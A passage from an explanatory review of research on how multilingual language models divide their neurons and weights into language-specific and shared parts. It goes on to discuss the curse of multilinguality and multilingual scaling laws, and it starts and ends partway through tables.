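| Spanish | −4.0 | 0.0 | −3.3 |
| Chinese | −1.3 | −10.0 | +0.7 |
| Program code | −17.3 | −24.0 | −16.0 |

The test is so small that most of the values for the three languages are compatible with no effect. The two exceptions are in Llama, where accuracy fell by 13.3 points without the English neurons and by 10.0 without the Chinese ones. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that Llama learned more mathematics from Chinese text than the other two models did, but this is an assumption about the training data, which they did not measure.

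The problems were all in English, which limits what the test can show. A neuron that handles Spanish words should matter little when the question and answer are in English, so the model should still solve the problems without it, whether or not its reasoning is shared between languages. A proper test would pose the same problems in Spanish, accept any answer with the right number, and zero the Spanish and English neurons in turn.

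The large losses from the code neurons are more informative because they suggest that mathematical reasoning depends on neurons that programming also uses. But some of the selected neurons may simply respond to numbers and arithmetic, which are probably rarer in the Spanish and Chinese samples.

### Core and language-specific parameters

Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, compared shared and language-specific parts in six models of roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters. Their units are individual weights, not neurons. They trained each model further on English, Chinese and French and scored every weight $w$ by multiplying it by the gradient of the loss:

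$$w\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

The size of this product approximates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. Weights that scored highly in all three languages formed the core, and weights that mattered mainly for one language formed that language's set. Cui and colleagues then zeroed the top 1% of each.

Zeroing the core weights in Qwen2.5 7B raised perplexity on English text from 6.75 to about 3.8 million, an increase of 13.2 nats in loss. This is worse than guessing evenly among the model's roughly 152,000 tokens, which would give a perplexity of about 152,000. Zeroing a language-specific set did more selective damage and left the model working. In 112 people listening to *The Little Prince*, zeroing the core weights also lowered the correlation between predicted and recorded brain activity by 60%. Zeroing language-specific weights had smaller effects, which were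 greatest in native speakers of the matching language.

This shows that the models have weights that every language depends on, but not that those weights represent meaning. A network also needs some weights to keep its activations in a workable range, and removing those would harm its performance in every language. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that general damage may explain part of the drop in how well the models predict brain activity. Their control, removing random weights, did far less harm, and they propose comparing ablations that damage the model equally. The experiment also can't show which layers contain the shared part, because they removed core weights in equal proportion from every layer.

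### Moving a concept between prompts

Activation patching avoids some of these problems because it moves information instead of destroying it. Researchers run a model on two prompts, copy an internal vector from one run into the other, and see how the output changes. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) used this method to test whether a model can change the concept and the language independently.

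In one experiment, researchers gave Llama 2 7B a source prompt for translating the German word for "book" into Italian and a target prompt for translating the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They copied the vector at the last position of the source prompt into the same layer of the target run.

| Layer where they copied the vector | Most likely output |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
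| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian |

The copied vector made no difference up to layer 11. Between layers 12 and 16, it encoded Italian as the output language but not yet the concept, so the later layers took "lemon" from the rest of the target prompt. From layer 17, it contained both. The output language therefore reached the last position before the concept did, and was available when the late layers selected a word. This order may depend on the task, since Dumas and colleagues note that a parallel study of factual recall found the reverse.

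These results do not yet show that the concept is the same in every language. The model might have one representation for the German word and another for the Spanish one, with a separate route from each to Chinese. To distinguish the two possibilities, Dumas and colleagues took the vectors for one concept from five prompts with different input languages, averaged them, and put the average in place of the word to be translated. If each vector is a sum of a concept part and a language part, the average is

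$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\big(z_{\text{book}}+z_{\ell_i}\big)=z_{\text{book}}+\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}z_{\ell_i}$$

Averaging the representations of "book" from German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian preserves the concept part in full and blends only the language parts. If these languages had unrelated representations of "book", the average would not represent the concept clearly, and translation should get worse.

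The model gave "book" in Chinese a higher probability with a vector averaged over prompts with different language pairs than with a vector from a single prompt. Averaging over several prompts with the same language pair didn't help in this way, so the number of examples doesn't explain the improvement. Five other models, including Llama 2 70B and Aya 23 8B, showed the same improvement. The model could also define the concept from the averaged vector. Measured by similarity to dictionary definitions, its definition was about as good as when the prompt named the word.

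Dumas and colleagues compare the averaging to a majority vote that removes noise. Some of that noise may be ambiguity. The German *Schloss* can mean "castle" or "lock", while the Spanish *castillo* means only "castle", so averaging the two would strengthen the meaning they share.

This is the strongest evidence here for a shared representation of meaning, although it covers only simple words, mostly for things people can picture. The researchers did not test concepts tied to one language, such as the German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods.

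### Circuits for the same task in several languages

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used circuit tracing to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Willison (2025) summarises one finding in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, writing that the model uses similar circuits when given the same prompt in three languages.

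*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes a task close to the worked example, in which the model had to give the opposite of a word such as "small". According to a review of the paper, the language-specific features were often near the input and output, while the more abstract features shared across languages were often in the middle layers. The researchers also changed one part of the computation at a time, switching the operation from antonym to synonym, the word from "small" to "hot", or the language, and these interventions worked well.

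We would expect this if the operation, the word and the language have separate representations. But according to the review, some interventions needed about four times the activation, and a model pushed that far may not behave normally. Finding an antonym is also an easy case for sharing, because the relation between "small" and "large" is much the same in many languages.

Grammar is a harder case because languages differ more in their rules than in their common adjectives. Zhang, Yu and colleagues studied English and Chinese and found evidence that models use the same circuit for a grammatical process that both languages have. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) also reports consistent circuits for equivalent queries across languages. Its method replaces the feed-forward blocks with a network of sparse features, each of which can contribute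 to several later layers. The researchers could switch the output language by changing a small set of frequently active language features in the final layers. This result supports the late stage of the account more directly than Zhao's late-layer ablations do.

### Is the middle neutral or English?

The case for English comes mainly from the logit lens, which applies the model's final output matrix to the vector at an earlier layer, as though that layer were the last. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) applied the logit lens to all three sizes of Llama 2. The tests used 139 Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English equivalents. The model had to translate a word into Chinese, repeat a Chinese word or fill a gap in a Chinese sentence.

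When Llama 2 translated the French *fleur* into Chinese, the intermediate layers gave "flower" before the last layers gave the Chinese character. The translation and gap-filling tasks typically followed this pattern. Neither the Chinese word nor its English equivalent had any noticeable probability in the first half of the network. The English word's probability then rose sharply and fell, and the Chinese word's probability overtook it and peaked in the last five layers. But in the repetition task, the Chinese word's probability rose alongside the English word's from the start.

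The logit lens can't establish that the model translates into English and back, because it describes a vector only by the output tokens it is closest to. Suppose a language-neutral vector for the concept of a flower has a dot product of 5 with the output vector for "flower" and 3 with the one for the Chinese character. The logit lens then makes the English word $e^{2} \approx 7.4$ times as probable as the Chinese character, even if the vector contains no signal that the language is English. Wendler and colleagues favor an explanation of this kind, in which the middle layers work in an abstract concept space that lies closer to English than to other languages.

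A different measure also shows a lean towards English. Tang and colleagues shifted text representations from one language to another by the difference between the languages' means, as Chang and colleagues did in XLM-R. They then measured how well the results matched translations in the second language. In Llama 2 70B, the match was clearly best when the second language was English. In the largest BLOOM model, which had a more balanced training mix, the match was good for several languages, including English and Chinese. The lean therefore seems to follow the training data, which also fits the dominance of Chinese in Chinese Llama.

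The averaging experiment by Dumas and colleagues rules out five separate representations, but the shared representation could still be English. If every language's word for "book" activated the English word inside the model, the five vectors would contain the same English representation, and their average would still translate well.

Training a model without English is a better test of whether shared representations depend on it. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* varied the proportion of English in the training data and found that models trained without any English developed the same kind of shared structure. Languages can evidently share representations without English as a pivot, although another dominant language might take its place.

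A further test could use distinctions that English lacks. French separates *savoir* (to know a fact) from *connaître* (to be acquainted with), and Spanish similarly separates *saber* from *conocer*, but English uses "know" for both. If the middle layers reduced the French verbs to "know", the model should confuse the two Spanish verbs when translating the French ones without context. A language-neutral representation could preserve the distinction even if the logit lens showed "know" for both verbs.

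## How do specific and shared parts arise during training?

Language-specific and shared neurons both arise from gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. During pretraining, the loss depends only on how probable the model makes the next token, and nothing assigns some neurons to French and others to every language.

### One update, two languages

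Suppose a model takes one training step on French text. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss and $\eta$ the step size, the loss on English changes by approximately

$$\Delta L_{\text{English}} \approx -\eta\; g_{\text{French}}\cdot g_{\text{English}}$$

As before, the gradient for a neuron's output vector at one token is its activation $a$ times $\delta$, the gradient for the block's output, so the neuron contributes $-\eta\,a_{\text{French}}\,a_{\text{English}}\,(\delta_{\text{French}}\cdot\delta_{\text{English}})$ to the change. The table shows three cases with a step size of $\eta = 0.1$.

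| Neuron | Activation, French | Activation, English | $\delta_{\text{French}}\cdot\delta_{\text{English}}$ | Change in English loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive on English | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Active on both, similar corrections | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Active on both, opposite corrections | 2 | 2 | −0.5 | +0.2 |

In the first case, French text can reshape the neuron without affecting English. A neuron that starts out slightly more active on French tokens will get more of its updates from French, which may make it more specialised. In the second case, training on one language helps the other, so sharing is useful even if the model has spare neurons. The third case is negative interference.

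This could also explain where the two kinds of neuron are. Near the output, the model has to produce *grand* in French text and "large" in English text, so the corrections differ. In the middle layers, the same change to a representation of size could help with both words. But the formula doesn't show whether gradient descent did this in any particular model.

### Languages and school subjects

Armstrong and colleagues attribute selective neurons to differences in the tokens that texts use. Chinese and English text consist largely of different tokens, so training on billions of them changes different parameters in different directions. Biology and physics questions in English share most of their words and grammar, so training on them updates much the same parameters. If this explanation is right, neurons should be selective for languages but not for school subjects.

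The results fit the prediction. About 1% of neurons passed the 60% threshold for a language or code, but none of the 939,008 did for a school subject, and in every model 99% of neurons had a share below 39%. But a probe, a simple classifier trained on the models' internal activations, identified the subject with over 85% accuracy. The models therefore represent the subject, but apparently without neurons dedicated to it.

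However, the measure makes subject neurons hard to find. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on the 2% of biomedical tokens that are technical terms, and 0.1 on all other text. Its average is 0.158 on biomedical questions and 0.1 on each of the other three subjects, so the biomedical share is only 34% of the sum of the four averages. The neuron would fail the test even though it responds strongly only to biomedical terms. A Chinese neuron passes more easily because nearly every token of a Chinese text is Chinese.

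Armstrong and colleagues also inferred the cause from finished models and did not vary the training data. A direct test would be to train two models on the same English and Spanish texts, but with the Spanish written in an invented alphabet for one of them. If token separation is the cause, the model trained on the invented alphabet should have more selective neurons.

This account is consistent with the overlap between related languages, which Gurgurov and colleagues also found in the 12 languages whose neurons they trained. But the overlap doesn't confirm the account, because similar grammar could also produce it.

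### English and an artificial copy

A model can learn shared representations for two languages even if they have no tokens in common. In *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, Dufter and Schütze (2020) trained small BERT models on English and an artificial copy of it. They split an easy-to-read New Testament into tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, then made the copy by adding 2,048 to each token's number, so the two "languages" had identical grammar and content but shared no tokens.

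To measure sharing, they took the vector for each sentence or word and checked whether the most similar vector in the other language belonged to its counterpart. The score averages the success rates for sentences and words in two layers, and a perfect score is 1. They compared a model of about 1 million parameters with one of 88 million, and also removed features that might help link the languages.

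| Setup | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Separate position vectors for each language | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Separate position vectors and special tokens, no random word replacement | 0.12 | 0.00 |

(Position vectors tell BERT where a word is in the sentence. Random replacement is part of BERT's normal training and sometimes puts a word from one language into a sentence in the other.)

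Dufter and Schütze hypothesise that a small model has to use its parameters efficiently and therefore represents the common structure once, while a large model has enough parameters to learn each language separately. They conclude that sharing requires a limited number of parameters. This conclusion is too strong, because the large model still scored 0.58 in the standard setup. In layer 8, both models matched 97% of sentences, but the large model's success rate with single words was 47%, compared with 79% for the small one. Extra capacity eliminated sharing only when the links between the languages were also weaker. The learning rate also differed, at 0.002 for the small model and 0.0001 for the large one, so size may not be the only cause.

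Similar content and structure mattered more than size. When each language got a different half of the text, the small model's score fell to 0.25, even with twice as many passes through the data. Reversing the word order of every sentence in the copy reduced the score to 0.01, although the model predicted missing words about as well as before.

Dufter and Schütze also trained models on English, German and Hindi Wikipedia. After further training on English XNLI examples, the standard model scored 57% in German and 45% in Hindi, where guessing gives 33%. Reversing the German word order lowered the German score to 41% but left the Hindi score almost unchanged. This is evidence that word order matters in real languages. All these models had the large architecture, so the experiment did not test the effect of size.

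### Sharing during pretraining

Sharing appeared late in the Bible experiment, after the model's predictions had largely stopped improving. Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, looked for a similar development in checkpoints of two BLOOM models, with 560 million and about 7 billion parameters. They also trained a 257-million-parameter model on equal amounts of text in 16 languages, including Spanish, Russian, Zulu and Swahili, and saved checkpoints more often.

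They first trained probes to identify the language of a text from the vector at one random token. At step 1,000, the probes did well in every layer of the smaller BLOOM. By step 400,000, accuracy had fallen to 57% in the first layer. Across the later layers, it rose until layer 5, fell again until layer 14, and then recovered towards the output. Language therefore became harder to read from the early and middle layers, though a simple probe can miss information that the model stores in a more complex form.

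They then looked for neurons that respond to a concept, such as "earthquake" or "joy". For 200 word senses, they took English sentences with and without the concept and machine-translated them into the other languages. They then listed the 500 neurons that best detected each concept in each language, as measured by average precision. Late in training, any two languages' lists for a concept shared about a sixth of their neurons, against well under 1% expected by chance. The shared neurons were mostly in layers 10 to 17 of 24. Most of the alignment developed between steps 1,000 and 100,000, and it changed little afterwards.

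Script mattered early in training. In the 16-language model, languages in Cyrillic and Latin script separated first, and by step 512 the language families had also formed groups. This fits the token explanation. But shared tokens cannot explain why, in BLOOM, the concept neurons of Tamil, Telugu, Kannada and Malayalam also matched closely, since these languages are related but have different scripts.

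A steering test suggests that concept neurons became less tied to one language during training. Riemenschneider and Frank used Spanish text to choose 500 neurons for a concept, then held them at their typical values while the smaller BLOOM model wrote freely. The model wrote mostly Spanish at step 10,000 and mostly English at step 400,000. Sample texts from the later checkpoint were still about the chosen concept, such as earthquakes or joy. When the neurons were chosen from Swahili text, the model did not write much Swahili at any checkpoint. Riemenschneider and Frank counted the languages systematically, but their evidence that the meaning survived is mainly the sample texts.

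One proposed explanation is compression, in which limited capacity forces the model to merge separate representations. The checkpoints show the merging but not its cause. Sharing can also develop without a shortage of neurons, because an update for one language can help another. The larger BLOOM model followed the same trends with more than ten times as many parameters, so limited capacity is not an obvious explanation. Training models of several sizes on identical data would be a better test.

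It is also unclear from the checkpoints how language-specific neurons develop, because Riemenschneider and Frank tracked neurons for concepts, not languages. The late-layer neurons in finished models could remain from the early, language-specific stage, or they could form later, once the middle layers are shared. Running LAPE on the same checkpoints would help to show which.

### Older and newer models

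*The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 released models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. These are separately trained models, not checkpoints of one run, and newer generations usually differ in training data and in other ways.

The study used a version of PLND to make a list of important units for each of six languages: English, Chinese, Thai, Swahili, French and German. A unit is "shared" if it is on all six lists, and "exclusive" to a language if it is on that language's list but not on all six. A unit that matters for five languages therefore counts as exclusive to each of the five. Each group made up roughly 0.3% of a model's units.

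The ratio of shared to exclusive units rose with each model generation, as did scores on multilingual tests. The correlation between them averaged 0.92 within groups of models from the same family and of similar size. But these groups are small (one consists of Qwen1.5, Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 at 7 billion parameters), and almost anything that improves with each generation would correlate with the ratio.

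Chen and colleagues also measured how much perplexity rose per unit when they switched off each kind. In the first Llama and in Qwen1.5, the rise was about the same for both kinds. In Qwen2.5, it was often several orders of magnitude larger for the shared units. Perplexity exaggerates such contrasts because it is the exponential of the loss. From a starting perplexity of 10, a loss increase of 2 nats adds 64 and an increase of 8 nats adds about 29,800, so a fourfold difference in nats becomes a 466-fold difference in added perplexity.

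They interpret the growing importance of shared units as the emergence of abstract thought. But worse performance in every language doesn't show what the units do, as with the core weights that Cui and colleagues removed. Some of the units may only keep the network running normally.

### Instruction tuning

Models are usually trained further after pretraining. Le and Li tested whether the neuron sets that CRANE found in the base version of Llama 2 7B still mattered in the chat version. The table shows how many percentage points multiple-choice scores fell in each model, with the base model listed first.

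| Neurons set to zero | English test | Chinese test | Vietnamese test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRANE, English | 11.0 → 3.1 | 6.7 → 1.4 | 9.1 → 7.0 |
| CRANE, Chinese | 2.1 → 0.8 | 1.6 → 0.3 | 3.8 → 3.3 |
| CRANE, Vietnamese | 10.6 → 2.9 | 6.5 → 2.2 | 14.9 → 12.0 |

Le and Li conclude that some of the neurons, most clearly the Vietnamese ones, keep their influence after tuning. But the change in influence depended on the test rather than on which set of neurons they switched off. For every set, tuning reduced the damage by more than 60% on the English and Chinese tests and by less than 25% on the Vietnamese one. Since only the Vietnamese test measures reading comprehension, tuning may have made the model more robust on exam questions than on reading passages.

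### Adapting a model to Basque

Llama-eus-8B is Llama 3.1 8B after further pretraining on Basque text. Sarasua and Saralegi (2025), in *Hizkuntzetarako neurona espezifikoak LLMetan?* ("Language-specific neurons in LLMs?"), used LAPE to find language-specific neurons in both models, with Wikipedia text in Basque, French, Spanish and English. Basque had the most in both models, but its count fell by about 17% after the further pretraining, while the other three languages' counts rose. The neurons' distribution over layers hardly changed, with a peak around layer 29 of 32.

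LAPE always selects about 1% of neurons, so when it selects fewer for Basque, it tends to select more for other languages. The rise in the other languages is therefore not a separate finding.

Switching off the Basque neurons also raised perplexity most in Basque in the original model, but not in the adapted one. Switching off the English neurons did not affect English most in either model. Sarasua and Saralegi suggest, as an unverified hypothesis, that a model spreads its knowledge of a main language over so many neurons that specific ones lose their function. This fits the report by Zhao's group that a Chinese-adapted Llama lacks language-specific units, but LAPE tends to miss neurons for a dominant language, which could produce the same result. Mean replacement of neurons chosen by the distribution-aware method revealed damage to English that LAPE missed, so it could test this possibility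 in the Basque model.

### Aligning answers with English

Multilingual alignment training is meant to make a model reason as well in other languages as it does in English. In *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?*, Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2025) studied one such method in two 7-billion-parameter models already tuned for mathematics in ten languages. The model writes several answers to a problem in a language such as Thai. A separate translation model then calculates how probable each answer is as a translation of the model's English answer, and training makes the model more likely to produce the answers that scored higher.

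They divided neurons into those highly active in one language, in several, and in all ten. Before alignment, switching off the first two groups together did more damage than switching off the first alone, so a language also depends on neurons it shares with only some others. They report that alignment increased the activation of each type in the layers where that type matters most, such as the all-language neurons in the middle layers. But they identified the neurons from answers to maths problems, so the changes may not extend to ordinary text.

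Earlier work found that aligning a few languages with English also improves languages left out of the training. Shared neurons could explain this, because training on Thai answers, for example, affects any language in which the same neurons are active. To test this, researchers could align a model on Thai while keeping the shared neurons' weights fixed, and see whether the languages left out still improve.

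## What is the curse of multilinguality, and how strong is it?

The curse of multilinguality is that a model of fixed size can get worse at the languages it already handles when developers add more. However, training on one language can also improve others through the neurons they share.

Adding languages changes several things at once. Suppose a developer trains a model on 100 billion tokens, with 4 billion for each of 25 languages. With 100 languages and the same total, each gets only 1 billion, and the model may get worse at French simply because it was trained on less French. The developer could instead keep 4 billion tokens per language. The amount of French then stays the same, but the total rises to 400 billion tokens, and the same weights have to fit four times as much text. The languages also share one vocabulary, and if its size is fixed, each language gets fewer vocabulary entries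 and the tokenizer cuts its words into more pieces. The strength of the curse therefore depends on which of these quantities the researchers hold constant.

### From 7 languages to 100

Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2020) introduced the term "curse of multilinguality" in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, which presented XLM-R. They trained encoders of the same size on sets of 7, 15, 30, 60 and 100 languages. Every set included English, French, German, Russian, Chinese, Swahili and Urdu. They then trained each encoder on English XNLI examples and measured its accuracy in these seven languages.

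Going from 7 to 15 languages improved accuracy, especially in Swahili and Urdu. Beyond 15, accuracy fell for high- and low-resource languages alike. Average accuracy was 71.8% with 7 languages and 67.7% with 100. The languages shared the training batches, so the original seven probably also got fewer training examples as others were added. Because the task's training examples were all in English, the score reflects both how well the model knows each language and how well the skill carries over from English.

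Conneau and colleagues recovered part of the loss by widening the residual stream from 768 dimensions to 960 for 30 languages and to 1,152 for 100. The wider 30-language model matched the 7-language one, but the 100-language model still lagged behind. They attribute the remaining gap to the vocabulary, which they had kept at 150,000 tokens. In a separate test with 100 languages, they enlarged the vocabulary from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens and narrowed the rest of the model to keep the number of parameters constant. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points, so the share of parameters given to the vocabulary matters as well as the total.

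The way developers sample the training text also determines which languages suffer. If language $k$ has $n_k$ sentences, its share of the training examples is

$$q_k=\frac{n_k^{\alpha}}{\sum_j n_j^{\alpha}}$$

A language with 100 times as much text as another appears 100 times as often when $\alpha=1$, but only about four times as often when $\alpha=0.3$, the value Conneau and colleagues chose. Lower values improved performance on Swahili and Urdu but reduced it on English and French.

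The final XLM-R model, with 100 languages and 550 million parameters, averaged 91.8 on a set of English tests, one point below the English-only model RoBERTa. About 256 million of its parameters are vocabulary vectors, and the rest of the network is about as large as RoBERTa's. The two models had different training data, so the comparison is loose, but a model can evidently cover 100 languages without getting much worse at English.

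### Gains for small languages, losses for large ones

Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger experiment in *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, with over 10,000 small models and 252 target languages. They trained each multilingual model on 1 million to 1 billion tokens of one target language, plus 10 million to 1 billion tokens drawn equally from ten other languages. They kept the amount of target-language text and its tokenizer the same when they added the other languages, so neither can explain worse performance.

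They measured performance as the amount of target-language text a monolingual model of the same size would need to predict the language equally well. The table shows the largest average gains for low-resource targets, and the losses for high-resource targets after adding 1 billion tokens.

| Text in the target language | Multilingual model size | Equivalent change in target-language text |
|---|---|---|
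| 1 million tokens | 8.7 million parameters | +12% |
| 1 million tokens | 45.8 million parameters | +33% |
| 1 billion tokens | 8.7 million parameters | −88% |
| 1 billion tokens | 45.8 million parameters | −63% |

Low-resource languages gained more when the added languages were similar to them, especially in grammar. High-resource languages were harmed slightly more by similar languages than by dissimilar ones. Target languages with 10 million tokens were in between, and adding 1 billion tokens of other languages hurt them in all but the largest models.

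Chang and colleagues conclude that limited capacity probably causes the drop in performance, since the drop was larger in smaller models. But their measure, which converts the drop into an equivalent cut in training text, may exaggerate the difference between models. Suppose ten times as much text lowers a larger model's loss by 0.10 nats. Removing 63% of the text then raises the loss by 0.043 nats. If ten times as much text lowers a smaller model's loss by only 0.05 nats, the same rise of 0.043 nats is equivalent to removing 86%. Chang and colleagues did find that small models benefit less from large datasets, so this effect could explain some of the gap between 63% and 88%.

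The number of added languages was always ten, so the experiment shows the effect of training a model on more text in other languages, but not of spreading the same amount of text across more languages.

### A scaling law with a term for languages

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, added the number of languages. For this part of their study, they trained models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters on mixtures of 4 to 50 languages, with an equal share for each language. The fitted law for the loss in one language is

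$$L = L_\infty + A\,\frac{K^{\phi}}{N^{\alpha}} + B\,\frac{K^{\psi}}{D^{\beta}}$$

$K$ is the number of languages, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens in that one language. $L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain however large the model and its dataset became. The second term is the loss due to limited model size, and the third is the loss due to limited data. ($\alpha$ is now an exponent of the law and has nothing to do with sampling.)

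The fit gave $\phi=0.11$ and $\psi=-0.04$. The positive $\phi$ means that a model of fixed size gets worse as languages are added, but each language also needs less text of its own because training on the others helps, which is why $\psi$ is negative. Longpre and colleagues call the result a mild curse, partly offset by transfer between languages.

Suppose a developer wants to multiply the number of languages by $r$ without raising the loss in any of them. The cheapest way is to restore each term to its previous value:

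$$\frac{N'}{N}=r^{\phi/\alpha},\qquad \frac{D'}{D}=r^{\psi/\beta}$$

For $r=4$, Longpre and colleagues calculate that the model needs 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as many total tokens. Each language then has about 32% less data than before, since 2.74/4 is about 0.68. For example, a model with 2 billion parameters, trained on ten languages with 20 billion tokens each, would grow to 2.8 billion parameters for 40 languages with 13.7 billion tokens each. Training compute is roughly proportional to model size times total tokens, so it rises by a factor of 1.4 × 2.74, or about 3.8. For a doubling of the number of languages, InfoQ (2026) reports factors of 1.18 for model size and 1.66 for total data. Applying these twice gives almost the same factors as for $r=4$.

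Under the law, the factors for $r=4$ imply that $\alpha$ is about 0.45 and $\beta$ about 0.15. The next table uses these values to calculate how the reducible loss, the part above $L_\infty$, changes when the number of languages quadruples but the model stays the same size.

| Share of reducible loss due to model size | Same tokens per language | Same total tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −3% | +16% |
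| 24% | 0% | +16% |
| 80% | +12% | +16% |

The middle row describes a model whose size and amount of data make the most efficient use of its computing budget. If every language keeps all its data, the harm from sharing the model and the benefit from the other languages cancel out. If the total amount of data is fixed, the loss rises by 16%, because each language has only a quarter of its previous text. A model that is too small for its data gets worse in both cases.

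Longpre and colleagues report in *ATLAS* that the number of languages affects the loss far more than model size or total data does, but their comparisons hold the total number of tokens constant. With 25 billion tokens and 50 languages, each language gets 0.5 billion, while the monolingual baseline gets all 25 billion. Much of the measured penalty must come from having less data for each language.

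The law simplifies by treating all languages alike. In *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models*, He, Benhaim and colleagues go further and propose that the loss for a language family depends only on that family's share of the training data, whatever the other languages are. Longpre and colleagues found evidence against this with another version of their law, which added separate terms for the three languages that most often accompanied the target language in training. This version explained 82% of the variation on language mixtures it had not been fitted to, compared with 66% without those terms and 70% for the law of He and colleagues. So it seems to matter which languages a developer adds, as well as how many.

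### Up to 400 languages

Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) question whether the number of languages is the problem. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, they trained 3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens. They always used 40 billion tokens of English and divided the other 60 billion among the most common other languages in a web corpus, varying the number of these languages from 25 to 400.

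They divided it in two ways. "Natural" sampling follows the amount of text available in each language. "Smoothed" sampling gives languages with little text a larger share, using almost the same exponent as XLM-R. The table shows the loss on English text.

| Other languages | Natural sampling | Smoothed sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.678 | 2.675 |
| 50 | 2.678 | 2.681 |
| 100 | 2.682 | 2.687 |
| 200 | 2.680 | 2.696 |
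| 400 | 2.678 | 2.707 |

With natural sampling, going from 25 languages to 400 made no difference to English. With smoothed sampling, English loss rose by 0.032 nats, raising perplexity by about 3%. Scores on English benchmarks changed by about a point or less, well within the margin of error.

The other languages did not have a fixed amount of text in this experiment. Their average loss also stayed stable with natural sampling but rose by up to 0.1 nats with smoothed sampling. Foroutan and colleagues then ran a control in which the existing languages kept their tokens when new languages were added, for instance when going from 25 languages to 50. Performance again did not decline with natural sampling, and loss rose less than before with smoothed sampling, so some of the original rise was due to lost data.

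They attribute the harm from smoothed sampling largely to data quality, because smoothing gives more weight to rare languages, whose web text tends to be noisy. This is plausible, but smoothing also increases the amount of text in those languages, which could itself cause the harm. Repeating the experiment with carefully cleaned text in the same languages would separate the two explanations.

The stable results with natural sampling, even at 400 languages, are also a weaker test than they seem, because the added languages are the rarest in the corpus and make up little of the training data. Every run included 60 billion tokens of non-English text alongside the English. Foroutan and colleagues varied how many languages supplied that text, while Chang and colleagues varied the amount of text and kept the number of languages constant. Both findings can be true if the amount of text matters more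 than the number of languages.

A second experiment by Foroutan and colleagues is closer to Chang's. They trained models with 1.1 billion parameters on 90 billion tokens in languages other than English and added up to 135 billion tokens of English, or 60% of the total. The loss in the other languages hardly changed. When they instead fixed the total at 100 billion tokens, the loss in those languages rose once English made up half or more of the data, because the models saw less text in them.

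In Chang's study, by contrast, adding text clearly harmed languages that had plenty of their own. One likely reason for the difference is that Foroutan's model was 24 times as large as Chang's largest. Another is that English may be an unusually useful language to add. In the *ATLAS* experiments with pairs of languages, English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 target languages.

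### Introducing languages in stages

If languages interfere with each other early in training, introducing them gradually might avoid the problem. Foroutan and colleagues compared four schedules for a 3-billion-parameter model. The first used all languages from the start. The second used only English for the first quarter of training, and the third began with English, Arabic, Chinese and Russian together. The fourth used English for the first quarter, added Arabic, Chinese and Russian for the second quarter, and introduced all remaining languages at the halfway point.

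None of the staged schedules improved the final result for languages other than English. Each time new languages were added, the loss in the earlier ones rose for a while and then fell back. English loss ended up lower when training started with English, but the models with the lowest English loss had also trained on the most English. These results don't rule out that some other staged schedule could help, but they give no reason to prefer one.

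### Two tests on unusual models

In *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization*, Rahbar (2026) studied lexical normalisation, which means rewriting informal spellings in standard form, such as "tmrw" as "tomorrow". Rahbar trained a model with only 1.49 million parameters from scratch on every number of languages from 1 to 12, in 390 runs. The score is 1 for perfect output and 0 for copying the input unchanged.

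The average score over ten languages was 0.312 when each was trained alone, peaked at 0.316 with two languages and fell to 0.191 with twelve. The English score fell from 0.384 to 0.088. Rahbar left Spanish and Italian out of this average because the model introduced more errors than it fixed in both, however many languages it was trained on. These two languages have the fewest examples of words that need correcting, and they did better when trained with other languages than alone.

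Rahbar also repeated the experiment with the total amount of data fixed. The average then fell 52% from its peak instead of 40%, which Rahbar takes as proof that the amount of data does not explain the decline. But fixing the total leaves each language with less data, so a shortage of data could also explain the steeper fall.

The main experiment is better evidence because each language kept all its data, but the model still had less time for each language. Training stopped after at most 8,000 steps of 256 tokens, or about 2 million tokens. This is enough to go through the English data 58 times, but the combined data for all twelve languages only 7 times. Rahbar acknowledges that the design cannot separate reduced exposure from other causes.

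Some conflicts in this task might not depend on model size. The model apparently reads one word at a time, without its context or a language label. The word "u" should become "you" in informal English but stay unchanged in Croatian, where it means "in", and no model could get both right from the letter alone.

*Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) provides a cleaner test because pixel language models read text as images and so have no vocabulary for languages to share. When the researchers added more languages while keeping the data and computation for each language constant, performance on four shared languages fell on all five benchmarks. Adding languages in a familiar script lowered performance as much as adding languages in new scripts. A larger model did better on every benchmark than the model trained on only the four languages. The curse can therefore occur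 without a loss of data or a crowded vocabulary, and a larger model can overcome it.

### When the curse appears and when it does not

Most of the disagreement comes from what each experiment held constant.

| Study | Languages | Training on each original language | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
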